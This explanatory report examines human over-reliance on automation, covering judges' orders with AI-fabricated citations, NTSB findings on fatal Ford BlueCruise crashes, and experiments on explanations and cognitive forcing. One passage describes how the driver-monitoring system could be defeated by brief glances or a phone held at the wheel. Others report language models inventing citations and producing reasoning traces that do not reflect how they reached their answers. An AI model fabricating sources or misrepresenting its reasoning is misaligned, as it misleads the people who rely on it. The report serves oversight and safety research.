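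Wingate had meanwhile replaced the temporary order with a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while a case continues, and the state appealed. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that at the hearing, a judge of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, asked how the panel could be confident that made-up citations hadn't swayed the decision. In *Loomis*, the court had accepted the sentencing judge's own assurance that the score made no difference.

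On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and ordered the case reassigned to a different judge. In the opinion, Judge Jerry Smith called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least", and accused Wingate of "issuing sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications". Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the final paragraph, which states the decision, so two of the three judges endorsed the harshest language. The panel didn't decide whether the law is constitutional, and it didn't sanction Wingate. The state can enforce the law again while the case continues.

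### What AI contributed

The Fifth Circuit relied on Wingate's own account of how the errors arose, which attributes AI use only to the first order. Law360's *'Grave Errors': 5th Circ. Boots Judge After AI 'Botch Job'* goes further than this evidence, summarising the ruling as a finding that the judge's careless use of AI led to the fabrications. Smith writes that the district court "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent" had manipulated the law, but this is sarcasm and not a finding about who or what wrote the injunction.

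| Order | Problem | What is known about AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Neals's opinion, 30 June 2025 | Fake quotations and misstated outcomes | An intern used ChatGPT for research, according to Neals |
| Wingate's first order, 20 July 2025 | Invented parties, quotations and declarations | A clerk used Perplexity in drafting, according to Wingate |
| Wingate's corrected order, 23 July 2025 | A nonexistent case | Not established, though the citation could be left over from the first draft |
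| Wingate's injunction | The panel also objected to misreadings of Supreme Court precedent | Not established |

Even for the first two orders, neither judge attributes a particular error to the tool. AI is by far the most likely source of the fake quotations and the unknown witnesses, since language models often produce such things and clerks hardly ever do. But judges misread precedents for centuries before AI existed, so the tool may not have caused those errors.

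### Who relied on what

The clerk and the intern probably showed weak automation bias, since they seem not to have looked for contrary evidence that was easy to find. Anyone in a judge's chambers can look up a case or compare a list of plaintiffs with the complaint without understanding how Perplexity works. The state's lawyers found the problems in two days. Technical opacity therefore had little to do with these mistakes, although the court created another kind of opacity when it removed the faulty order from public view.

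It is less clear that the judges relied on AI at all. If their letters are accurate, both orders went out before the normal review, and Neals didn't know that the intern had used ChatGPT, so he couldn't have been deferring to it. On this account, the fault lies in how the judges supervised their staff and controlled what went out under their names. That is a serious fault, but an intern's own errors could have gone out in the same way.

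The corrected order is harder to excuse, because by then the court knew that the first version contained inventions and had a specific reason to check every name and citation in the second. The corrected order still cited the nonexistent case. Whether the case came from Perplexity or from a person, the court failed at the check that would have protected it from a bad AI draft.

No one involved has argued that nobody is responsible. Wingate writes that it is his job "to ensure the veracity of all cases cited". The federal courts also issued guidance to their staff on 31 July 2025, just after both orders. According to a summary by the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), judges and staff are accountable for all work they do with the help of AI, and so are those who approve its use. They should independently verify all AI output and shouldn't delegate decisions to AI. The courts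 declined to release the guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*.

Both judges have since changed their procedures. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* records that Neals put the ban on AI drafting in writing, and that Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft and a printed copy of every case it cites. Printing the cases is a sensible precaution because someone has to find each case first, which should expose any that were invented.

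Checking that the cited cases exist wouldn't catch every error, however. A draft can cite only real cases and still omit the best argument for one side or summarise the evidence in a slanted way. A judge who reads a fluent draft before forming a view of the case may never notice such errors. The known incidents are a poor guide to how often judges rely too much on AI drafts, because they came to light through errors that an opposing lawyer could quickly prove.

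## Can drivers supervise a car that steers and brakes itself?

A judge who doubts a risk score can stop and read the file, but the driver of a partly automated car has to keep watching the road and be ready to take over when the system fails, which it rarely does. If ordinary people can't sustain that attention, the person in the driver case may not have had a fair opportunity to notice the stopped car. Long before anyone sold such a car, psychologists doubted that people could do this kind of job.

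### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge studied operators in process industries, such as power generation. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process can make the problems with its human operator worse:

1. Designers automate because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people whatever they can't work out how to automate. Usually this means monitoring the system and taking over when it fails.
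2. People are bad at monitoring. Vigilance experiments published in 1950 suggested that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching something on which very little happens for more than about half an hour.
3. Taking over requires skill, and skills decay without practice. An expert who has spent months watching may handle the controls like a novice.
4. It also requires an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to build one. Someone who has to act at once must do so with very little information.
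5. People usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual at a time when they have less.

If the machine was installed because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator also has no good way to judge those decisions. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

Only part of this applies to drivers. Most still drive by hand some of the time, and braking for a stopped car takes little skill. They can also see the stopped car themselves, so they don't need to judge the system's reasoning. The points about vigilance and knowing the current situation apply better, although the half-hour limit may not apply, because more happens on a motorway than on a gauge that never moves.

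Bainbridge's remedy for poor vigilance was an automatic alarm, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm fails. In the driver case, the alarm and the brakes failed together because both depended on detecting the stopped car. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response would work, and that the process should not be built if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. This argument applies less clearly to Level 2 cars, because a driver who sees a stopped car doesn't need time to work out what has gone wrong, as a reactor operator does.

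### How long can a driver look away?

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) investigates two crashes in Fords and reviews research on drivers' attention. It cites a simulator experiment in which Horrey and Wickens (2007) measured how quickly people driving by hand responded to a hazard after glancing inside the car. Hazards were rare and began only when the driver looked up, leaving about 2.5 seconds before a collision. After glances longer than 1.6 seconds, drivers took 2 seconds on average to respond and crashed more often. After glances shorter than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds and never crashed.

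The driver had more time. The stopped car came into view six seconds ahead, which is about 616 feet at 70 mph. A driver who takes two seconds to respond travels 205 feet before braking, and braking as hard as a modern car can on a dry road takes roughly another 165. That leaves nearly 250 feet, so the driver could have looked away for about two seconds after the stopped car appeared and still have stopped in time. They would have had longer if they could change lanes. But people supervising a system with their hands off the wheel may respond more slowly than people who are already driving, so the driver may have had less time to spare.

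Looking at a hazard also doesn't guarantee noticing it. Wolfe and colleagues (2019) showed people short clips of road scenes, half with a hazard. Younger viewers needed about a quarter of a second to be right 80% of the time, and older viewers about 0.45 seconds. But when Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) put hazards in only 1% of scenes, viewers missed 57% of the sudden, obvious ones. A car that handles nearly every hazard itself makes those that need the driver's response similarly rare. Still, these viewers had only a fraction of a second to look, and someone watching the road for six seconds would probably do much better.

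### What drivers do on real roads

Several road studies that the NTSB cites found that drivers using a Level 2 system do other things more often, and look away from the road for longer at a time, than when they drive by hand. Mueller and colleagues (2025) found that in everyday driving with systems that require hands on the wheel, drivers triggered the first hands-off warning once every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. Reagan and colleagues (2025) compared earlier and later systems from the same manufacturer. The later ones steered for longer without interruption, and their drivers spent considerably more time on other activities.

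Drivers in these studies may have been able to watch the road but chosen not to. Some may switch the system on because they want to use their phones, or look away on easy stretches where it seems safe. Differences between makes of car also suggest that attention doesn't depend only on a fixed human limit. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed owners of three makes. The share who were comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% by make, and the more comfortable owners reported doing more things other than driving while using it. The three makes may attract different kinds of driver, but the company with the 52% figure still has reason to review its design and advertising.

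### The San Antonio crash

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling in the middle lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, with BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in hands-free mode. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. Neither the Ford's driver nor its automation braked or steered to avoid the Honda. The Ford hit it at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone, killing the Honda's driver.

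The road was straight, dry and lit. An attentive driver would have had a clear view of the Honda for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds, and at least some of its lights were probably on. Another driver had swerved around it shortly before.

A camera in the Ford tracked the driver's gaze. In the last five seconds, according to the NTSB, the driver looked at:

- the central screen for 1.4 seconds, then the road for 0.4;
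- the screen for 1.6 seconds, then the road for 0.4;
- the screen for 1 second, then the road for 0.2.

At 74.7 mph, a car covers about 110 feet per second, so the Ford travelled about 550 feet in those five seconds. The driver watched the road for only 110 of those feet. The driver told police about following directions to a charging station, and said of the Honda, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

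Each look at the screen was shorter than two seconds, the longest glance that federal guidelines for in-car screens recommend, but the driver looked at the screen too often and at the road too little in between. The car alerted the driver to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after the driver had looked elsewhere for at least five seconds straight. The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

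The NTSB blamed distraction and overreliance on the automation for the driver's failure to respond. Maps distract people in ordinary cars too, but someone steering by hand can't easily look away for five seconds without drifting out of the lane. BlueCruise kept the Ford in its lane, so the driver had no drifting to serve as a reminder to look back at the road.

### The Philadelphia crash

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The temporary limit was 45 mph, and the Ford was going 72.4. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of both stopped cars died, one standing beside the cars and the other apparently climbing out. Again, neither the Ford's driver nor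 the system had braked or steered to avoid the collision.

Several things besides automation contributed to this crash. The NTSB estimates that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre. Pennsylvania presumes impairment at 0.08. A blood test also found THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis. On a clear road, the Elantra would have been in view for about five seconds at the Ford's speed, compared with nearly eight at the speed limit. But another car ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped vehicles and may have hidden them until late.

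The system classified the driver as looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact. But a photograph taken by the same camera two seconds before impact shows the driver's hand near the top of the steering wheel, around a dark, rectangular object that looks like a phone. Records show no call or text at that moment, and investigators couldn't examine the phone, so the NTSB describes phone use as likely rather than certain.

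### Why the cars didn't brake

Ford designed BlueCruise's cruise control not to slow down for a stationary vehicle when the car is travelling above 65 mph, unless the sensors have previously detected that vehicle moving. At long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and braking hard on a motorway for no reason is dangerous too.

Automatic emergency braking is a separate system, and it was switched on in both cars. It brakes only when the camera and radar together detect an obstacle with very high confidence. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of zero on a scale of zero to five. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to brake for a stationary vehicle at high speed at night.

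The owner's manual tells drivers to keep their eyes on the road and says that the cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but it doesn't specifically mention the 65 mph cut-off. The NTSB considers that the San Antonio driver, who had owned the car for almost 12,000 miles, understood the system's limitations, but it is hard to see how the driver could have known about a limit that was missing from the manual. The driver knew, or should have known, that the system could fail, but probably didn't know that Ford had designed it to ignore a vehicle like the Honda at that speed. Ford did know, and a driver with that specific knowledge would have been plainly reckless to look at the map.

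Emergency braking should improve under a federal standard that applies to most new cars from September 2029. It will have to avoid hitting stationary vehicles at speeds up to 62 mph, and at least activate at speeds up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit a stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. According to a study the NTSB cites, the lower impact speed would cut the probability of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

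### How driver monitoring works and fails

Some driver monitoring systems detect only whether the driver is applying force to the steering wheel. In hands-free mode, BlueCruise instead uses a camera on the steering column to track the driver's eyes and head. It counts the driver as distracted when they look anywhere but the windscreen, and gives an alert after five continuous seconds. If the driver doesn't look back at the windscreen, the alerts become more urgent, and eventually the car slows to about 6 mph or stops.

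In these Fords, a forward glance of 0.2 seconds was usually enough to reset the timer. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2, and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, watching the road only 4% of the time. The San Antonio driver showed a less extreme version of this pattern in the last five seconds, and the system classified the driver as attentive with medium to high confidence.

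After the Philadelphia crash, investigators had a test driver in the same model of car look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. Whether the phone was upright or sideways, the system recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen. The camera faces the driver, so it couldn't capture what was between the driver's eyes and the road.

Euro NCAP, a European organisation that rates new cars for safety, sets stricter criteria for its top ratings. The NTSB compares them with what the Fords did:

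| | The two Fords | Euro NCAP's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Counted when they add up to 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road needed to reset the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds for repeated short looks |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

The San Antonio driver exceeded the limit of 10 seconds in 30, and none of the recorded glances at the road would have reset the count. A system that met these criteria would probably have warned the driver again, though perhaps only in the final seconds. Another warning might not have helped, since the driver had already received two in half a minute and gone back to the screen.

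The criteria in the table date from October 2025, so they are not a fair test of whether Ford was careless when it built a 2022 model. The NTSB considers Ford's approach better than relying on steering force alone, and notes that two American organisations rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors. But it should have been clear without a European standard that a fifth of a second is too short a look at the road.

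Better cameras would still measure only where drivers look. Victor and colleagues (2018), whom the NTSB cites, found that drivers can see a hazard and still expect the car to deal with it. This is strong automation bias, and an eye-tracking system would classify such a driver as attentive.

### How the board divided its findings

The NTSB adopted 20 findings. Two explain why the Ford drivers failed to respond, and both state that the driver had "adequate opportunity" to identify the hazard and begin to avoid it. Four criticise Ford's design choices:

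- brief glances could reset the distraction timer;
- the monitoring system couldn't tell a phone in the line of sight from the road;
- drivers could use BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off, or set the speed assistance to allow 20 mph over the limit;
- the data that cars sent to Ford did not include direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment.

About half a dozen other findings concern federal regulators. There are no national performance standards for driver monitoring, no guidelines for Level 2 design, and no requirement to record whether a Level 2 system was on. Regulators had missed a legal deadline for a rule requiring technology to prevent drunk driving. Another finding concerns the driver of the Honda in San Antonio. His or her blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes intoxication, which may be why the car was stopped in the lane.

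In its statements of probable cause, the board attributed both crashes primarily to the drivers. It found that the San Antonio crash was caused by the driver's distraction and overreliance on the system. The Honda's position and the system's inability to detect the car contributed. It attributed the Philadelphia crash to the driver's impairment and likely phone use, stemming partly from overreliance, and listed the driver's speeding and Ford's poorly integrated speed controls as contributing factors. The board did not mention driver monitoring or the missing federal rules in either statement.

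The board criticised Ford and the regulators without withdrawing anything it had said about the drivers. Although it was assigning causes rather than blame, its division of causes fits the view that many people can be responsible at once better than the view that responsibility moves from the user to the maker.

The investigation also suggests that makers may not know much more than drivers about how their systems fail. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when investigators contacted the company. But this ignorance is a poor excuse, because Ford chose what data its cars would send.

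### Earlier crashes

The NTSB had been warning about inattentive drivers since it investigated a fatal 2016 Tesla crash in Williston, Florida. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected force on the steering wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The crash led to the board's recommendations on detecting inattention and restricting where such systems work. The board sent them to six manufacturers, but not to Ford, which didn't yet sell Level 2 cars.

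Before a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, a Tesla driver was playing a game on a phone while Autopilot was on. According to the NTSB, driver inattention or distraction stemming from overreliance was among the probable causes of every Level 2 crash it had previously investigated. Nobody investigates the trips on which a driver looked up in time, so these findings don't show how often drivers fail to supervise the car.

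Paying someone to supervise the car may not be enough either, since the safety driver in Uber's test car may also have been distracted when it crashed in Tempe in 2018.

### The regulator and Tesla

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, similarly criticised Autopilot's weak controls on driver attention. Its more recent investigations concern Full Self-Driving.

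In October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of 2.88 million Teslas with "Full Self-Driving" (Xinhua, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*, 2026). It was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

A separate NHTSA investigation concerns poor visibility. By July 2026 it had reached engineering analysis, the last stage before the agency closes an investigation or pursues a recall, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Electrek. It covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which glare, fog or dust had impaired the cameras. NHTSA demanded records related to an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "Radar saves us". Tesla had begun removing radar from its cars in 2021, and the document may show what the company knew about the risks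 of relying on cameras alone.

NHTSA is also examining 15 marketing statements by Tesla and Elon Musk, and Tesla's decision in 2024 to change the alert for degraded performance from red to yellow and remove its sound. Bainbridge wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously", and the new alert seems less obvious than the old one, particularly to a driver who isn't looking at the screen.

News reports have continued to identify fatal crashes involving Teslas with driver assistance on. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two in which the Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) covers a crash in which the car killed a man after crossing the central reservation. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson,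 2026) reports three more.

Redactions in the federal records make it hard for the public to learn what happened in these crashes. Knowing that a system was "engaged" is little help in deciding who was at fault. In the Texas crash of June 2026, for example, Full Self-Driving was engaged, but the driver had overridden it with the accelerator.

### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

A maker could defend selling partial automation, even though drivers sometimes stop watching, if it prevented many more crashes than it caused. Good evidence shows that collision warnings and automatic emergency braking reduce crashes, but cars can have both without steering themselves. The defense therefore depends on whether adding automated steering reduces crashes further.

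The best evidence the NTSB cites is a 2024 study by Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation. Cicchino compared Nissan and BMW cars that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar models that had only crash avoidance features, and allowed for other differences, such as headlight quality. The cars with Level 2 systems did not have lower crash rates. The institute concluded that these systems are mainly a convenience. But the cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better or worse. The study also doesn't show that Level 2 makes driving more dangerous overall.

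Federal crash reports can't show whether drivers can supervise a car that steers and brakes itself. Since 2021, manufacturers have had to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds before the crash. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total. Ford had reported 35, and nine manufacturers had reported fewer than ten each.

Part of the difference comes from how companies find out about crashes, so a company that collects less data can look safer. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported incidents from data its cars sent, whereas Ford's cars were not set up to send such reports.

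The reports also don't include how far people drove with the systems on. Suppose one company's customers drive 4 billion miles with its system and have 2,000 crashes, while another company's customers drive 20 million miles and have 30. The first company has far more crashes, but its rate is only 0.5 crashes per million miles, compared with 1.5 for the second. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report these miles as well as crashes.

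Comparing crashes per mile with and without these systems is fair only if the roads, cars and drivers are similar, because people often use the systems on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. The comparison also has to account for crashes that drivers prevented by taking over just in time, since those trips would otherwise count as safe ones for the system.

### Could the driver have done otherwise?

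The NTSB writes that decades of research have "conclusively shown" that people have significant limitations in maintaining attention, which makes them poorly suited to monitoring automation. It also concludes that both Ford drivers had adequate opportunity to see the hazard and react. These claims are compatible, because the second is about what an attentive driver could have done. On the capacity account, blame also depends on whether the driver was able to be attentive.

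The San Antonio driver probably could have supervised the car. The crash came about 26 minutes into the drive, and the driver had switched between manual and automated driving several times, so they had not been watching passively the whole time. A wandering mind also doesn't explain why they kept returning to the map. They could have looked up for longer after either alert, or left the motorway to check the directions. They seem to deserve some blame, though less than if Ford had told them about the 65 mph cut-off.

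Someone who has drunk as much as the Philadelphia driver may be unable to respond to a hazard, but they could have decided not to drive. We can therefore blame the driver without relying on research about vigilance. The decision to drive was probably the earlier, knowing failure that even the tracing account requires.

Both crashes differ somewhat from the driver case, in which a sober driver on a familiar route may just have been looking at the scenery. According to the research, such a driver's attention will probably lapse at some point over several months. But the research doesn't show that any particular lapse was unavoidable, and a driver who looks away for four seconds could usually have looked back after one.

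A maker with many customers, however, can estimate how many of its system's failures will happen while the driver isn't watching. In the earlier example, the maker could expect its system to miss about a thousand stopped cars a year. If drivers watch properly 95% of the time, and their lapses are unrelated to the system's failures, about 50 of those failures will happen when nobody is watching. Each of the 50 drivers might have been able to look up, but telling drivers to pay attention won't reduce the number to zero.

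This makes it reasonable to blame the driver for the lapse while holding the maker responsible for a design that makes common lapses deadly. The driver deserves little blame for looking at the scenery for three seconds after months without trouble, but ignoring two alerts is a serious failure.

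## Do explanations and other safeguards reduce over-reliance?

Explanations do little to help a driver with six seconds to react, but they might help a judge catch errors, as a list of the missed court dates would have done in the judge case. However, they may also make people more willing to accept any output, whether it is right or wrong.

An experiment that reports only overall accuracy can't distinguish these effects. Suppose a system gives right advice in 75 cases out of 100, and people follow 60% of its advice whether it is right or wrong. If explanations raise this to 80%, people follow right advice in 60 cases instead of 45, and wrong advice in 20 cases instead of 15. Their decisions improve overall, but they catch fewer of the system's errors. The test for over-reliance is therefore whether explanations help people reject wrong advice.

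### Kinds of explanation

Some explanations show which inputs mattered. For a risk score, this could be a list of factors with the points each one added. For an image, it may be a heatmap, which software can make by covering one part of the image at a time and recording how much the output changes. Such an explanation can be exact if the tool only adds up points, but with a neural network it is usually an approximation. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that different methods often give conflicting accounts of the same output.

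A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the output, such as "With one fewer conviction, the recommendation would have been release." It accurately reflects the tool's behaviour, because it comes from running the tool on the altered record. But it describes that behaviour only near one case, and can't show whether the tool weights its inputs sensibly.

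Language models can also give reasons in ordinary prose. Some produce a reasoning trace, text generated before the answer, and companies often show users a summary of it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite evidence that these traces don't always reflect how the model reached its answer. Their own experiment suggests that users can't tell when an explanation does. Participants rated genuine traces as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer 56.5% of the time, compared with 83% for justifications that a different model had written afterwards.

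### Do explanations expose wrong advice?

In an influential older experiment, people often followed an AI's wrong suggestions even when explanations came with them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements and listed the ingredients it had recognised. When it was wrong, it had overlooked the main source of carbohydrate, so people could have spotted the mistake by comparing the list with the photograph. People working alone identified the right ingredient in 49% of these cases. Among those who saw the suggestion and explanation straight away, only 8% did, and 64% followed the wrong suggestion. No group saw suggestions without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations made things worse or just failed to help.

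Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it further. In their own experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made their decisions more accurate because people followed the AI's advice more. The explanations did not help them reject the advice when it was wrong.

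Palod and colleagues tested language models on 125 high-school graduates, using science and mathematics problems too hard for most of them to solve. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
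| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures support this better for one-sided arguments than for traces, which barely changed how often people accepted wrong answers. Arguments on both sides did best, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven percentage points could easily be due to chance.

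The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues' *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). They gave 80 people logic questions from the American law school admission test, along with answers from an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answers corrected 27.5% of its mistakes. People who also saw its explanations corrected 47.5%, which is still less than half. They also accepted more of the AI's right answers, and got 72.5% of the questions right overall, more than the AI did.

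The same researchers got a different result with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing piece of a pattern. Twenty-seven people answered alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the answer. After they saw the explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy stayed about the same.

The difference may arise because people can check a written argument against a written question line by line, which is harder with a description of shapes. The experiments also used different AI models, so the quality of the explanations may have differed. *From Text to Trust* (2025) may matter more for courts because it tested analyses written by a language model in a task where people predicted reoffending. The analyses didn't significantly change people's accuracy or their reliance on the AI.

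Being able to check an AI's answers seems to reduce over-reliance. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources that people could verify reduced reliance on wrong ones. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence more reported relying less on the AI, and those who used its explanations more reported relying on it more. This is only a correlation, and sceptical people may be more inclined to look at evidence.

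Leaving out the model's judgment may also help. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), when the model was wrong, seeing its evidence, reasoning and judgments together roughly halved raters' odds of answering correctly. Without the judgments, the harm was smaller and not statistically significant. A court could apply this by showing the judge a defendant's verified record without the score.

### Judges and imaginary defendants

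Few of these participants had any professional stake in the answers. For *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) instead interviewed eight sitting American judges who already used the Public Safety Assessment. The judges thought aloud while deciding hypothetical cases, then saw counterfactual explanations and could change their decisions.

The explanations changed none of them. At first the judges took the hypothetical changes for facts about the defendant. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them, because they saw their job as deciding about the actual defendant. Coaching made no difference. Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is the cause, since judges are used to asking what would have happened if a defendant had acted differently, but not if the defendant had been someone with a different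 past.

Eight judges are too few to establish how judges in general respond, but the study suggests that a faithful, simple explanation can still be useless to the person who receives it. In the judge case, "With no missed court dates, the score would be low" contains a valuable clue, but a plain list of the missed dates, with case numbers, would give the same clue without the judge having to imagine another defendant.

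### Experts who could see the mistake

Even clear evidence of an error may not stop people from over-relying on AI. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of student work that had received 5 out of 10. A checklist marked each of its five parts right or wrong, so the fair grade was easy to work out. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved a 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI.

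When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it chose a grade 1.4 points away from the fair one on average, compared with 1.6 points for those who thought an AI had given it. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the distance from the fair grade by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

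Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to teachers' belief in the AI's ability and responsibility. This is doubtful because they measured these beliefs after the teachers had chosen a grade, and teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's, even when the mark was harsh. Most of the uncorrected error was also present when teachers thought a colleague had given the mark, which suggests that much of the problem is simply reluctance to depart from any existing mark.

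A risk score that is wrongly high is also a harsh error. If judges behave like these teachers, they may be slowest to correct a machine when its mistake would send someone to jail, but this needs to be tested with judges.

### Making people think first

Buçinca and colleagues wanted people to form their own view before accepting the AI's. They tried three designs, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions:

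- people decided first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer;
- people waited 30 seconds for the suggestion;
- people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The three ways of forcing people to think worked about equally well. On meals where the AI chose the wrong ingredient, together they cut the share of people who followed its choice from 64% to 48%, and raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People who never saw the AI still did much better on these meals, with 49% finding the right ingredient. Across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, the three methods made no significant difference to people's performance.

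People also found these designs more complex than just seeing the suggestion and explanation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a trade-off in which the designs that reduce over-reliance most also tend to frustrate users. A busy court might therefore abandon them or let judges click through them.

Deciding first suits the judge case well, because a judge who had to record a provisional decision before seeing the score would have to open the file, and would then know that the score conflicted with the file. This would take a few extra minutes, which is little compared with four months in jail.

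Deciding before seeing the AI's output protects judges from being swayed by its conclusion, but it works less well for AI-written drafts. *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, by Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, discusses a study of a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges decided the outcome and then had a language model write the justification. The model's text always supported the outcome the judge had chosen, so judges could easily overlook mistakes that favored their decision.

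### Confidence, warnings and accountability

A system can show how confident it is so that people know when to look more closely, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. *PaperTrail* cites two laboratory studies in which displays of uncertainty or confidence reduced over-reliance or helped people catch errors. In the meal experiment, adding the AI's confidence to its explanation made no significant difference. In the visual puzzles, people who saw the probability of each possible answer corrected 37.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 16.2% for people who saw a written explanation, but the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant. The probabilities didn't improve accuracy on the logic questions.

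Cohen and colleagues also considered a fixed rule that accepts the AI's answer when its top choice is well ahead of the next, and otherwise uses the person's answer. They calculated afterwards, from the same people's answers, that this rule would have raised accuracy on the puzzles from 60.5% to 69.5%, so it still needs to be tested on new answers. In a court, the rule would also mean letting the AI decide the cases where its top choice was well ahead.

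A displayed confidence level can't reveal the mistake in the judge case. The instrument correctly applied its formula to another person's court dates, so its output could look as certain as any other. In the driver case, the car couldn't display low confidence about an obstacle it hadn't detected.

An easier safeguard is to warn people that the AI makes errors. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had received information about AI errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those who had not received it. But noticing that a system makes errors is easier than catching a particular one. The students in Skitka's experiment knew that their monitoring aid was fallible and still followed most of its wrong directives. This is a reason to doubt that the written warnings *Loomis* requires are enough on their own.

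Skitka's group had more success with accountability. Jovchevski and colleagues report that people made fewer commission and omission errors when they knew they would have to account for their accuracy or their overall performance. Being accountable for a different part of the task didn't help. Making judges account for how many cases they clear may therefore not make them check scores more carefully.

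### Reflection machines and defeaters

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two tools that interrupt the user when there is something to think about. A reflection machine shows the user questions instead of answers. A doctor might see questions about why the system suggested this diagnosis, what else could explain the symptoms, or whether anything about the patient is unusual. A defeater presents a reason to doubt the output. An undercutting defeater presents a problem with the data or the method, while a rebutting defeater presents evidence for a different conclusion.

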